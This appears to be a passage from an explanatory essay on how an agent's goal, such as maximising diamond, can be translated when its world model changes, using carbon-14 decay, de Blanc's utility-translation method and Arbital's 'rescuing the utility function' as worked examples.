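If ρ and τ are both exact transformations, so is τ∘ρ, as Rubenstein and colleagues proved. Suppose i is an intervention on the nuclear model, ω_ρ translates it into an atomic intervention, and ω_τ translates that into an intervention on diamond. Then

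τ(ρ(P_N^do(i))) = τ(P_A^do(ω_ρ(i))) = P_D^do(ω_τ(ω_ρ(i))),

where N, A and D label the nuclear, atomic and diamond models. The first equality holds because ρ is valid and the second because τ is. The agent can therefore keep using its old high-level model. Beckers and Halpern note that the same holds for uniform transformations, which have to work for every probability distribution over the background conditions.

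This difference matters for isotopes, which are forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Mined diamonds contain practically no carbon-14, so an atomic model that omits it could pass as an exact transformation for them. It would not be a uniform transformation, because the match depends on carbon-14 being rare, and an agent that could manufacture carbon-14 could make it common.

The function τ∘ρ exists even if ρ is not a valid abstraction. The agent can still take any nuclear state, count the protons and bonds, and work out how much diamond there is. But it can't rely on the old atomic model to predict what will happen to that diamond, so it has to predict with the nuclear model and then apply τ∘ρ to the result.

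### When carbon turns into nitrogen

Carbon-12 and carbon-14 form the same kinds of bonds and look the same to the atomic model. But carbon-14 decays to nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. Suppose the toy atom and its four neighbours are all carbon-14. Each is still carbon after one half-life with probability 1/2, and the decays are independent, so all five are still carbon with probability

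(1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

Even if the decays did no other damage to the lattice, the atom would be very unlikely to remain diamond, whereas the old model predicted no change.

| Time | Chance of diamond in the atomic model | Chance of diamond in the nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.9994 |
| 100 years | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1,140 years | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5,700 years | 1 | 0.03 |

The map ρ therefore fails the abstract invariance condition. It gives the same atomic description to five carbon-12 atoms, which will all still be carbon after 5,700 years, and to five carbon-14 atoms, which probably won't all be. If only one of the five were carbon-14, the probability that all five would still be carbon would be 1/2. Treating LDL and HDL as a single variable, total cholesterol, is a similar mistake.

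The agent can make a similar repair by dividing carbon into two kinds in the atomic model and adding a rule for the decay of carbon-14. Diamond can still include both kinds, so its definition does not change. But a high-level model that records only whether an atom is diamond now, and not which isotope it is, cannot predict how long it will stay diamond.

Some differences between isotopes don't require such a repair. Carbon-13, which makes up about 1 per cent of natural carbon, is stable, so the agent could group it with carbon-12 if it cared only about bonds. (The tutorial mistakenly calls carbon-14 the second most common form.) An engineer who used diamond to cool electronics might still want to distinguish the two, because diamond made of nearly pure carbon-12 conducts heat better.

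Whether the old model is good enough also depends on the time period. Wentworth and Lorell discuss systems where one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets scrambled. The unchanged part is then an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end. Suppose an atom is equally likely to start as carbon-14 or nitrogen. Checking which element it is a year later leaves only about 0.0009 bits of uncertainty about how it started, but checking after 5,700 years leaves 0.69 bits. So "carbon" is a good concept for linking this year's atoms to next year's, but not for linking carbon-14 atoms across thousands of years.

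The diamond maximiser would care about long periods because its score adds up the time atoms spend as diamond. Under the old model, it would have no preference between carbon-12 and carbon-14. Under the nuclear model, if the toy atom and its four neighbours were all carbon-14, the toy atom would remain diamond for about 1,650 years on average. If all five were carbon-12 and nothing disturbed them, it would remain diamond for a whole million-year plan and score about 600 times as much.

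### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

These calculations assume that ρ is already known. For small models, de Blanc proposed a formula that constructs the translation by comparing the predictions of the old and new models. Arbital's claim that nobody has even a candidate formula for utility rebinding is therefore a little too strong.

Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The available actions and observations are the same in both models. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the method works as follows:

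1. Choose a translation φ from new states to old states, and another, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Both can be random, and φ⁻¹ doesn't have to be a true inverse.
2. For each action, predict its result in the new model by translating the state with φ, applying the old model and translating back. Measure how far φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ is from T₁ˣ.
3. Do the same in reverse, using the new model to predict what happens in the old one.
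4. Measure how far the observations differ after translation, by comparing A₀φ with A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ with A₀.
5. Adjust φ and φ⁻¹ to make the total difference as small as possible.
6. Score each new state by the average old utility of the states that φ assigns to it. This gives the new utility function U∘φ.

The total to minimise is

Σₓ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

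where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. (De Blanc's printed formula multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes in the two observation terms, so this version follows his explanation in words.)

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end, and the position next to it, with its counterpart in the old corridor. It assigned the new middle position to each of the two old inner positions with probability of about one half. The new goal was therefore to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

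The answer is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end, the same φ would give that position a score of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether the middle should count for half.

Colthurst (2013) objects that U∘φ can have the right mathematical form without being what the agent should want. Suppose a corridor has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the agent prefers higher numbers. It then finds that each position contains ten smaller ones, numbered 0 to 99 along the corridor. If φ maps each new position to the old one that contains it, positions 90 to 99 all score 9, so the agent has no reason to move from 90 to 99.

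Colthurst proposes giving the agent preferences about utility functions themselves, such as that they be smooth, symmetrical or simple. The agent would choose the utility function that best fits these preferences while keeping the average score of the new positions inside each old one equal to the old one's score. A commenter replied that de Blanc's φ is random, so scores do not have to jump. This is partly right. If the four positions in de Blanc's corridor scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would score about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The middle position gets an intermediate score, but the steps are uneven, and the method gives no reason to prefer uneven steps to equal steps of 0.75.

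A more serious problem is that the translation can depend on the length of the time step. For example, an old model might have two states, carbon and nitrogen, neither of which turns into the other, while the new model has carbon-12, nitrogen and carbon-14, which decays into nitrogen. The agent can only wait, and its sensors distinguish the elements but not the isotopes. If each time step lasts one half-life, minimising de Blanc's total translates carbon-14 as carbon with a probability of about 0.76 and as nitrogen otherwise. An agent that valued carbon at 1 and nitrogen at 0 would then value carbon-14 at about 0.76. With steps of one year, it would value carbon-14 at more than 0.9999.

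Under Arbital's definition, a carbon-14 atom is fully carbon until it decays, whatever the time step. De Blanc's method mixes up what an atom is now with what it may become, because φ has to account for both. If the goal also adds up scores over time, the agent will penalise carbon-14 twice, once through φ and again when it predicts the decay.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also leaves open how to handle new sensors, continuous models and time steps of different lengths. Instead of using two models, a designer could start with one large model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

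### What the new parts should inherit

A translation also needs a reason for valuing what the new model contains. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule that if something people value turns out to be made of certain parts, they should value those parts, arranged in that way, as they valued the whole. For example, someone who values warmth should not despair on learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles, because warm water is still warm.

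Arbital acknowledges that consistency alone does not require the default rule. An agent could consistently value only heat that has no parts, and so value nothing in a world of particles. AIXI-atomic is in much the same position with diamond. The argument for the rule appeals to people who have not yet decided, on the grounds that they could not reasonably expect the lowest level of physics to match their original concepts.

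This rule is sensible for a simple change, such as learning that carbon atoms have nuclei. It is less helpful when one concept turns out to cover two kinds of thing. Arbital's example is somebody who valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as a single thing, warmth. By default both would keep their value, but she might reasonably change her mind about the peppers once she learned the difference.

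The 1900 chemists face the same choice with carbon-14. The default rule would count both isotopes, as Arbital's modern definition does. But if the chemists wanted diamond because they thought it would last forever, they might prefer to exclude carbon-14, which decays. This is a choice about the goal, as with the borderline cases of diamond in different trades. Arbital compares it to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have many but not all of a person's mental abilities. An agent could know every relevant fact about neutrons or brains and still need to ask people what they want.
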